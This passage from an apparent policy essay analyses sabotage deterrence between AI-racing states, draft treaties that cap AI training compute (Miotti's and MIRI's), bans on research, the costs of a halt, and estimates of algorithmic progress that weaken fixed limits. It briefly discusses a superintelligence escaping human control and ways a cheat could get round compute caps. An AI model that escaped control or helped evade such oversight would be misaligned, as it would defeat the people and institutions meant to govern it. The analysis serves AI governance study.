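Delaney points out that states already treat cyberattacks as fairly normal, while missile strikes on civilian AI projects are far outside accepted conduct. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that seems harmless. But they add that the American government risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that either country might take a similar risk if its rival were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories would make an attack even more likely.

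The builder might also mistake a serious warning for a bluff. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" and followed them with little action. He thinks the American government would be more willing to back down if China restrained its own programme at the same time. This seems right, because a state that attacked American data centres while expanding its own would look as if it wanted to win the race rather than stop it.

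A builder that takes the threat of sabotage seriously could respond by hurrying, which would make the project more dangerous. A 12-month project that faces a 5% chance of crippling sabotage each month has about a 54% chance of finishing. Cutting four months of safety testing would raise that chance to about 66%.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives further reason to worry about haste, though it models the timing of AGI deployment rather than sabotage. It identifies a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which competitors deploy at an expected loss because they expect to lose at least as much if a rival deploys first. This range grows as the shared catastrophe gets worse. The paper predicts that even smaller AI disasters would not slow the race, since the first to succeed would still take nearly everything. It contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and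 Moon, in which mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. That model covers whether to start a race, so threats and negotiations may work much better before the race begins.

Even the transparency that Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend could encourage states to rush. Roussel and colleagues cite an earlier model by Armstrong and others in which knowing too much about a rival's progress makes a catastrophe more likely, because the competitors then spend less on safety. Inspections that reveal a close race might therefore do harm unless the states had also agreed to slow down.

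### A promise that nobody can enforce

Most of the dangers described so far involve some misjudgement. In his 1995 work on the causes of war, Fearon explained how two states could fight even if they understood each other perfectly.

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1, and one of them is building superintelligence. Its rival can secure 0.4 by attacking now, but expects to keep only 0.1 if the project succeeds. An attack would also leave the builder with 0.4 and destroy the remaining 0.2. Compared with an attack, both states would gain from any peaceful split that gave the rival more than 0.4 and less than 0.6, such as an even split.

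The builder therefore promises to leave its rival at least 0.4 after the project succeeds. But by then the builder could take 0.9, and the rival could not resist. The rival foresees this and attacks, because it expects 0.4 from attacking and only 0.1 from waiting. Both states end up with less than the treaty would have given them. Better intelligence would not help, because both already know every number in the example.

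The builder could solve the problem by giving the rival, in advance, something worth at least 0.3 that the builder could never take back. The rival expects to keep 0.1 anyway, so it would then have at least the 0.4 it expects from attacking. If the builder gave exactly 0.3, it would keep 0.6, which is more than it gets from a conflict. But it is hard to find something that a state with superintelligence couldn't take back, since it might be able to recover money, territory or weapons whenever it liked.

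*Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States could make such a promise more believable. It could publicly pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty and stake its reputation on doing so. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country would need a good reputation abroad less. A financial penalty for breaking the promise might seem enormous today but be trivial after rapid AI-driven growth. The paper also warns that a country's intentions can change, because a sincere president may leave office or be changed by the prospect of overwhelming power.

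The paper argues that war is easier to avoid when states are uncertain. An adversary may doubt that AI can bring total dominance, that the United States is on course to achieve it, or that the American government would use it against them. Suppose the rival in the example keeps 0.5 if it is never dominated and 0.1 if it is. It then does better by waiting as long as the chance of domination is below 25%. If it thinks each of the three conditions has a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the combined chance is about 34% and it attacks. If American promises lower its estimate for the third condition to 50%, the combined chance falls to 24.5% and it waits. A promise can therefore prevent a war even if the rival only partly believes it.

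Delaney offers another reason why a rival might expect more than 0.1. A dominant United States might decide that subduing China was not worth the lost trade or the danger from any surviving Chinese warheads. On the other hand, if successful sabotage only caused a delay, the rival would face the same choice again once the builder had repaired the damage.

### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

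States have attacked other countries' nuclear programmes several times, which provides some evidence about how targets respond. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it started operating. Iraq lost its most visible route to a bomb but then put more effort into enriching uranium in secret. Inspectors discovered the scale of that work only after the 1991 Gulf War. The raid did not start a wider war, partly because Iraq was already fighting Iran.

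Stuxnet, a computer worm that came to light in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz by changing how fast they spun. According to MIRI's essay, it probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced the damaged machines and later installed many more. Stuxnet is the most encouraging precedent for covert sabotage because it did not lead to open war, but it delayed Iran only briefly.

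In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Over the following weeks, American estimates of how long the strikes had set back Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months to about two years. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire ended twelve days of fighting. Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for its stock of highly enriched uranium.

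Sabotage delayed the work in each case, but neither government gave up its nuclear programme as a result. The attacks on Osirak and on Iran in 2025 also made the remaining work harder to observe. This could be a serious problem for MAIM, because each attack might make the next one less accurate. However, these cases are better evidence about sabotage than about threats of sabotage, because an attack happens only after any threat has failed. A government that quietly dropped its nuclear plans for fear of an air strike would leave much less of a record.

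The comparison with AI has other limits, some of which make sabotage look less promising. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Enriched uranium takes years to produce and nobody can copy it, whereas a developer can store copies of a model in several places and run one on whatever chips survive. Destroying a data centre also harms ordinary customers, since the same chips may be running hospital software or processing business queries.

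Other differences favour sabotage. A two-year delay could wipe out an AI developer's entire lead, whereas a country that gets the bomb two years late still has the bomb. Frontier AI also depends on advanced chips from a few suppliers, so a large data centre might be harder to replace than Iran's basic centrifuges were. The nuclear record gives good reason to expect sabotage to cause delay, retaliation and greater secrecy, but it cannot show how much a delay would matter in a race to superintelligence.

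### How better hacking changes the threat

AI systems became much more capable at cyberattacks during 2026. This seems to help MAIM, because a rival that can disable a data centre through its software has less need for missiles. Such an attack would kill fewer people and might be easier for both governments to play down. It would also cost less, so states with weak AI industries could take part.

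The same systems can help defenders find and repair flaws. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that a leap in cyber offence would probably bring a leap in defence too, so the net effect is unclear if both sides have equally good AI. But their AI may not be equally good, because the state most likely to want sabotage is the one that is behind in AI. Its rival would have better AI for defence, and the gap could widen every month.

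A weaker state has a reason to attack early if it expects sabotage to become less likely to succeed. In the earlier MAIM example, sabotage was worthwhile for the rival if it had more than a 40% chance of success. If that chance is 60% this year but will fall to 30% next year, sabotage is worthwhile only this year. The rival may therefore attack before the builder has crossed any line that both sides recognise.

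Better hacking may also help saboteurs more than it helps deterrence. To deter the builder, a rival has to convince it that an attack would succeed, but if the rival reveals a secret way into the builder's computers, the builder can close it. Rendall and colleagues describe a related danger, that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that hidden intrusions had already compromised its systems. Both sides might then expect to win.

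It could also become harder to identify the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods, or that a swarm of AI systems with no clear operator could carry out the attack. An unidentified saboteur can still deter a builder, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, but blaming the wrong country could cause escalation. For example, an American president who blamed China for a Russian attack could start a war with China.

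### Giving rivals less reason to attack

Mueller sorts the ways to prevent an attack on AI projects into three groups: making it likely to fail, making it too harmful to the attacker, and offering the rival something better. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy based on the first two, in which the United States would harden and conceal its projects and commit in advance to massive retaliation. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be if rivals did not coordinate well on red lines and escalation.

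In the example based on Fearon's work, such a strategy would reduce the 0.4 that the rival can get by attacking. If that fell below 0.1, the rival would no longer attack, but nothing would restrain the builder. The rival would also have a strong incentive to strike while the defences were still being built.

Other proposals would increase the 0.1 instead. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, put more weight on resilience. They would make the AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or limit its pace. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* suggests sharing the winner's prize,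 which would leave the loser with more but would again depend on the winner keeping its promise.

An advantage of resilience is that a state doesn't need to believe anyone's promise. If Fearon is right that countermeasures such as decoys and unpredictable movements can protect nuclear forces, those forces would already provide much of this resilience. He adds that a rival could never fully test a plan to destroy them all, and he expects AGI to give a state only limited power to coerce a nuclear-armed country. If leaders in Washington and Beijing agreed with him, they would have much less reason to sabotage each other. Mueller stresses that leaders' beliefs matter more than whether those beliefs are true.

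China's leaders might not want to attack in any case. Mueller suggests that they could let American companies do the pioneering work, steal or copy the results, and try to make better use of them. Sabotage would then interrupt research that China hoped to benefit from. But this strategy, like secure nuclear forces, offers no protection if the first superintelligence escapes human control. A state that feared this would still have a reason to attack.

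Abecassis would move the line to an earlier stage, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can observe these more easily than the automation of research, and would have more time to respond. He accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. States would also have to restrict data centres that were not yet dangerous, which they would probably accept more readily if everyone had agreed to the same limit beforehand.

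## Draft treaties that cap or halt AI training

Since 2023, several researchers have drafted treaties that would put the same limit on everyone's AI training, with no exception for a joint laboratory. The drafts differ mainly in how states would check compliance, whether research must stop too, and who could lift the limit.

### The compute cap of 2023

Andrea Miotti, a co-author of the MAGIC paper, drafted a treaty based on the paper's moratorium. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) includes some principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, another 2023 proposal.

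Each state would ban civilians and its armed forces from developing, possessing or using AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. Developers of systems above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP would have to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits and information security. States would also ban AGI and superintelligence outright, regardless of how much compute they needed.

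The ban on use would have required governments to switch off GPT-4, which was already on sale and far above the cap. The separate ban on AGI is there because better methods might produce AGI below the cap. But Miotti defines AGI as human-level performance "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks", and two governments could easily disagree about whether a particular model had reached that level.

States would also rehearse stopping a dangerous training run, set up a hotline, protect whistleblowers and report where their large concentrations of chips are. They would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, which Miotti expects to fall as methods improve. But the treaty commits them only to negotiate in good faith about a verification agency and access for independent evaluators. Until those talks succeeded, each state would depend on its own intelligence services and on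 what its rivals chose to report.

The future agency would also study how to control powerful AI. The moratorium could end once the agency had "compelling evidence" that it could build AGI and superintelligence safely, so the same agency would both judge the evidence and build the systems.

### The agreement drafted by MIRI

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Four of their colleagues then drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It has fifteen articles, with notes on the reasoning and precedents for each. A summary that MIRI published in May 2026 sets the same limits, and the agreement appeared in conference proceedings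 that July.

Article I forbids states to develop superintelligence or permit work that materially advances towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, so under the draft, states will presume that a developer is trying to build superintelligence if it exceeds the training limits without authorisation. Inspectors need not prove the developer's intent.

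Article III puts an Executive Council of the United States and China in charge. The council acts only by consensus and oversees a technical body that runs the agreement from day to day. The head of that body can change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

The council could admit more members, though Scher and colleagues prefer to keep it small so that it can react quickly. A small council favours enforcement over fair distribution. Under Article XIV, the council can amend the agreement by consensus among its own members, so India or Brazil could be bound by a rule it never accepted. A country that withdrew in protest would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

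*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, has the same training limits but spreads power more widely. Its council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Members decide most questions by simple majority and none has a veto, so other states could order an inspection in China or the United States against that country's wishes. Baruch proposed a similar rule in 1946. The version that gives the United States and China vetoes is easier for those two countries to accept but harder for other states.

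#### The training limits

Article IV contains the central rule. Its limits are close to those of the 2023 treaty, but it leaves existing models in use.

| Training compute | Miotti's treaty | The MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^21 FLOP | No restriction based on compute | No approval needed |
| 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP | Safeguards required | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Safeguards required | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
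| Above 10^24 FLOP | Development and use banned | New training banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an older model | No separate rule | Banned |

In the middle band, a developer would submit all its training code and data. The run could use only methods on an approved list, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing. The technical body could examine copies of the model during training and order a pause. It could also make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP. The draft doesn't specify what would justify an inspector's refusal, so either country could withhold approval to hold back a competitor's industry.

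The upper limit is well below what developers already use. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit, and that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. DeepSeek could keep offering R1 and adjust it with up to 10^23 FLOP of further training, a fortieth of the original amount, but could not train a replacement on the original scale.

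Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that in advance, so they limit training compute instead. They set the limit below the level at which they expect danger, partly to allow for better methods. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the great powers scrap dozens of large warships, is an arms control precedent for a limit below existing levels.

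#### The chips

Articles V to VII deal with hardware. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility. Owners would keep their chips, but those with small clusters would move them to a larger site and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues chose 16 based on how long a hidden cluster would take to reach the training limits. They assume that the chips run at half their capacity and use 8-bit numbers, which roughly double an H100's speed.

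| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | When authorities should have found such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | About 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

A group with 16 unmonitored chips could train a small model in a week but would need two years to reach the prohibited level. Article V gives states 120 days to move every cluster above the limit into declared sites, but the appendix allows two years to find the smallest of these clusters. A state could therefore miss the 120-day deadline without trying to cheat, and its rivals would have to decide whether the delay was deliberate.

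New chips would stay under supervision from the factory to the data centre. The council could also cap yearly production, so that no state could gain enough capacity for a breakout, a rush to build superintelligence before others can stop it. Inspectors would check that chips were running permitted models instead of training prohibited ones. If they couldn't tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

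Later articles cover short-notice inspections, disputes and tests of new models. Article XII would let states, as a last resort, sabotage or attack a project trying to build superintelligence, which would put the threat of sabotage behind MAIM into a treaty.

### The ban on research

Article VIII would restrict research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many unmonitored sites, new ways to make AI chips, and more powerful or efficient chip designs. The technical body would decide whether states must monitor or ban each kind of research. States could not fund, publish or teach banned research. Work on a particular use, such as drug discovery, would stay legal if it did not make AI more capable in general.

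Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but think a cap would fail without them. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 within the 10^24 limit after about 15 months. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of up to sixty each year, which would shorten the wait to about four months. Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

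Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, a gain equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need few specialised chips, in which case a cap on training compute would achieve very little.

Another argument for the ban is privacy. If methods kept improving, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller machines, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues think such monitoring would be wrong even if it worked. The ban would restrict thousands of specialists partly to avoid monitoring everyone who owns a computer.

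The paper proposing the agreement estimates that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and the most important chip companies employ about a million. Under the agreement, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. The agreement also protects people who report violations and offers them asylum. These measures would work much better for the few thousand people at the frontier than for the millions who know the basics. A small team with a new idea and ordinary computers might escape notice.

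The closest American precedent for a ban on teaching machine learning methods is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even outside government. In 1979, the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb but then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether this rule violates freedom of speech. A ban on teaching machine learning methods would raise the same question about a much larger field, in which much of the knowledge is already public.

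Research on specific uses would also be hard to separate from research that advances AI in general. The researchers who invented the transformer first presented it as a better method for machine translation. Under Article VIII, their project might have looked like harmless work on one application until they had results. Safety research can also advance AI in general. Training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as a way to make AI follow people's wishes, but it also made chatbots much more useful. A strict ban could therefore slow the research needed to end the halt. Scientists could still study the frontier models that existed when the agreement began, and the technical body could permit larger runs for safety evaluations, but it would have to judge the risks of safety research case by case.

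### How the halt would end

Scher and colleagues expect that the halt might have to last for decades. They suggest four conditions for lifting it:

- a strong field of alignment research that has solved relevant problems for years;
- established agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems;
- a globally monitored development project that proceeds with caution.

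World leaders might also demand progress on unemployment, concentrated power and other problems.

None of these conditions appears in the fifteen articles. Article XV makes the agreement last indefinitely, and the Executive Council can change it whenever both members agree. Either the United States or China could keep the halt in place after scientists had met all four conditions. The two countries could also agree to lift it before scientists had met any of them, perhaps because both economies were struggling. A treaty that mentions extinction in its preamble should probably specify what would justify ending the halt.

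According to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), about 68,000 people had signed the Statement on Superintelligence, a petition from late 2025 that calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". MIRI's list omits the condition of public buy-in. Public consent would be hard to measure in China, but without this condition two governments could restart development over the objections of most of the world.

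In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke reviewed major arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. He recommends a five-year agreement for AI, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties still disagreed after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more or let it end. The fixed term would reassure a government that fears a permanent ban. But Finke concedes that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend the time preparing to race.

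Finke also doubts that a global project is a good condition for lifting the limit, because such a project might require unprecedented cooperation. Any state whose participation was required could keep the halt in force by refusing to join. The alignment condition has the same weakness as MAGIC's small steps, because success with older or smaller models would be limited evidence about a superintelligence.

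### Why the agreement is so strict

Scher and colleagues call the incentive to cheat illusory. In terms of the payoff table near the beginning, they think racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint. This makes it an assurance problem, in which each side will hold back if it is confident that the other will too. A treaty would then rely mainly on inspections to provide that confidence.

Some governments may still believe that they could control a superintelligence and win. The agreement includes sanctions and force to deal with them, but it does much less to distribute benefits and burdens among countries. The United States would give up its lead and most other countries would accept rules made by two powers, in return for safety and continued access to chips.

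The agreement has to be global because a national pause would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the United States and China both halted, developers elsewhere would overtake them within a couple of years.

#### Waiting or pausing briefly

Scher and colleagues argue against letting development continue until it becomes clearly dangerous, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous and because chips would spread to more places in the meantime. Barnett adds that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Once someone had trained a dangerous model, governments would therefore have to find and monitor much smaller clusters. They could not rely on ordering its deletion, because the files of the largest openly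 available models take up only about a terabyte, and no state could prove to its rivals that it had destroyed every copy.

The agreement permits existing models to run because, in August 2025, they did not seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. This assumption is the part of the agreement most likely to become outdated. In August 2026, Barnett still assumed that existing models were not dangerous in this way. If a model in use could already do much of the research towards its successors, limiting training would no longer be enough.

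Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. They want an agreement that can last longer because experts disagree about how hard alignment is, and because leaders can shorten a long halt if the work goes well. Extending a short halt might be harder, since the states that most wanted to resume training would only have to wait for it to expire.

Some AI companies hope to speed up alignment research by having AI systems do it. Scher and colleagues think this might succeed if the industry were much more cautious than it is today, but they would not rely on it. Early systems may be too weak to solve alignment, and stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it.

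#### A joint project or a conditional limit

Like the critics of MAGIC's exemption, Scher and colleagues reject an immediate joint project because an international laboratory would know no more than a company about how to align a superintelligence. They would start the project at the end of the halt, when safety methods would be available. Countries would therefore wait much longer for any shared benefits.

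The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Rebecca Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025, would let developers train above a compute threshold if they accepted audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk became unacceptable. Governments would give up much less now under this treaty, and it might attract those that doubt the danger. But its success depends on auditors recognising a dangerous model in time, which Scher and colleagues believe nobody can yet do reliably.

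In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a stricter ban than MIRI's, covering AGI as well as superintelligence, and favors building powerful tools that stay under human control. His cap on training is looser, at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit, but he would also cap the speed at which a system may run. Companies could keep improving their models for some time under his training cap, which should make it easier to accept, but it would leave a smaller safety margin if the dangerous level turned out to be lower than he expects.

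The choice between these designs depends largely on how hard alignment is and how much warning there would be. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that Yudkowsky and Soares defend the claim that superintelligence is dangerous much more fully than the claims that a treaty is the best remedy and that states must enact it now. Scher and colleagues argue for both claims about the treaty, but their case relies on alignment being difficult, which they say they do not fully defend. A reader who expects alignment to take five years, or dangerous abilities to appear gradually, has good reason to prefer a milder treaty.

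### What the halt would cost

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo useful AI, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It could also help authoritarian governments. They think these drawbacks are worth accepting to avoid even a 10% chance of human extinction, since regulators in fields such as nuclear power act against far smaller risks.

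#### Lost benefits

During a halt, people would keep the AI they already had and gain new systems for particular uses, but they would lose the benefits of more capable general systems. Those benefits could be large. About 60 million people die each year. If a 20-year halt delayed medical advances that would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, 120 million more people would die, or 1.5% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the halt would save more lives than were lost to the delay if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points.

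If the advances would have prevented half of all deaths, the required reduction would rise to 7.5 points. Over 30 years it would be about 11 points, more than the whole 10% risk. The calculation leaves out future generations, which would favour a halt, and other ways AI might improve people's lives, which would favour development. But it shows that someone can accept the 10% figure and still reject a halt of several decades. The objection is much weaker against a halt of five or ten years, so it matters a great deal that the agreement contains no conditions for ending.

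#### Authoritarian misuse

*Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025), a blog post about an earlier MIRI paper with similar measures, calls those measures "unsettlingly authoritarian". It objects to chip tracking, centralised data centres and hardware that authorities can monitor and shut down. It suggests that these controls may do more harm than the dangers they are meant to prevent, because governments could abuse or corrupt such powers and rarely give up new ones willingly.

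Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse central data centres, monitored training and the tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because one to ten people might control the first superintelligence and use it to rule permanently. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants, control exports and conduct extensive surveillance. Narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries could reduce the danger of abuse.

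MIRI's own view weakens the comparison with a permanent dictatorship. A few people could rule through a superintelligence only if it obeyed them, and Scher and colleagues do not expect developers to solve alignment in time. The reply should persuade people who are more optimistic about alignment, since they have more reason to fear whoever controls a superintelligence. Someone who shares MIRI's pessimism would accept the agreement in order to avoid extinction, but would still want to limit its powers.

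Monitoring chips seems easier to contain than monitoring researchers. It would cover large clusters, which few individuals own, and inspectors could often check how chips were being used without reading private data. Monitoring researchers is more worrying because a government that already persecutes its critics would have an internationally approved reason to question scientists and follow their careers. The draft lets a researcher's own government oversee interviews by foreign officials, to prevent misconduct, but a Chinese researcher who knew of a secret project could hardly describe it with a Chinese official in the room.

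Confidential reporting channels and asylum would mainly help people who could get themselves and their families out of the country. In November 2025, MIRI said it planned to discuss the threat of authoritarianism in a later post. Its blog had since covered the choice of thresholds, secret projects and countries outside the agreement, but by September 2026 it listed no post devoted to that threat.

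## How long limits on computing power would work

MAGIC, Miotti's treaty and the MIRI agreement all set their main limit at 10^24 FLOP of training compute. The limit is a proxy for what a model can do, so it works only while a given amount of compute produces roughly the same ability. Algorithmic progress steadily weakens any fixed limit by reducing the compute that developers need, but how quickly it does so is very uncertain.

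### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The estimate that Scher and colleagues use, a factor of 3 a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a paper led by Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI. Ho and his co-authors started from a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it learns from. They adjusted it to treat a newer model as if it were larger and had learned from more text than an older one of the same actual size, with both advantages growing over time. They then estimated the growth rates from published results. The compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. The data cover 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast collection of text. The estimate therefore leaves out later stages, where much of the recent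 progress has happened.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured ability instead of error. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into one scale and assumed that a model's ability *C* depends on its training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for the same ability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). The central estimates were 0.297 for Δ*b* and 0.168 for *k*, which give a factor of about 6. But the estimate of *k* comes from only twelve models across three generations of Meta's Llama. One generation implies a factor of 4, another 5 and the newest 20. The full range runs from 1, at which a compute limit would never weaken, to 50.

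The highest estimate comes from the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It estimates "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a level of ability falls after someone first reaches it. For each level on an index of ten tests, the post fits a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any before them. Across levels, the compute needed fell by a weighted average factor of 57 a year, and the median was 16.

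The results for single levels ranged from about 2 to 30,000, so there is good reason to distrust any precise figure. A commenter suspected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had inflated the average. Without them, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The post's best estimate is 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. DeepSeek trained a model with about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 2025. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* predicted that by September 2026 someone would match that model's score with 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and the commenter predicted 3 × 10^23. Both expected that within a year, developers could stay well below MIRI's limit and still match a model trained with well over it.

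Other estimates are nearer the bottom of the range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of 3 that Gundlach and colleagues derived from the falling price of using open models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the factor could be 10 or more, but that some estimates would change nearly tenfold under different statistical assumptions.

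The catch-up rate would probably apply only to the first part of a halt. Developers who are behind know that their goal is achievable and can often train on answers from the leader's model. Under a cap, they could catch up this way with the best models that existed when the treaty began. After that, progress would depend on new ideas, because there would be no stronger model to follow unless someone had cheated.

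### What happens to a fixed limit

If research continued, the limit would have to fall every year to keep the same abilities out of reach. If the computing power needed to train a model with those abilities fell by a factor of *r* each year, the limit would have to fall a hundredfold, from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP, in ln 100 / ln *r* years.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until the limit must be 10^22 FLOP | Time until a 10^24 run matches a 10^27 run with today's methods |
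|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| Factor of 6 | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| Factor of 16 | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| Factor of 60 | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

The MIRI agreement requires no approval for training below 10^22 FLOP. If its thresholds stayed the same, then after 4.2 years at the lowest rate a developer could train, without telling anyone, a model that the agreement had banned at the start.

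This would not necessarily be dangerous, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level they fear. The last column shows how long such a margin might last. If danger begins at 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, the level at which Aguirre would cap training, a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP would give between 20 months and six years of protection. The actual length is unknown, because nobody knows where the danger begins.

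The fastest rates cannot last, because after five years at a factor of 60 a year, a single H100 could match today's 10^24 run in about three seconds. But just 14 months at that rate would be enough for a run that needs no approval to match one at today's limit.

### The allowance of sixteen chips

The MIRI agreement lets people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and a training run uses 40% of that, 16 chips perform 6.4 × 10^15 a second. At that rate, they reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^24 in about five years. Scher and colleagues give shorter times, a week and two years, because they assume faster arithmetic and higher utilisation.

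A patient cheat could shorten the five-year delay by waiting for better methods before starting to train. If the compute needed for the same result falls by a factor of 3 a year, the quickest plan is to wait about 18 months and then train for 11 months. The result would match a 10^24 run with the original methods after two and a half years. At a factor of 6, the plan would take about 21 months in total.

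To preserve the original five years, the treaty would have to shrink the allowance along with the training limit. If the allowance shrank by a factor of 3 each year, it would fall from 16 chips to about five after one year and below one after two and a half. Scher and colleagues say the allowance might have to fall to eight chips, but they expect clusters of under 100 chips to be hard to find.

Small training runs may benefit less from new methods than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) contrasts an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold efficiency gain over ten years (2.7-fold a year) with a gain of perhaps 20-fold (1.35-fold a year) for runs of 10^16 FLOP. Most of the measured gain at large scale came from the switch to the transformer. The smaller gain for small runs is mildly reassuring about hidden clusters, but even a run of 10^22 FLOP is a million times larger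 than the small runs in that comparison.

### Computation that the limit misses

A model can also improve by doing more computation when someone uses it, as "reasoning" models do when they work through a problem at length before answering. In the data that Ho and colleagues used, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 on the index in MIRI's post with reasoning switched on and 41 with it off. The training limit does not cover this extra computation, because it applies only to operations that change a model's parameters. The cost would not deter many attackers either. MIRI's post cites a study in which AI systems developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each.

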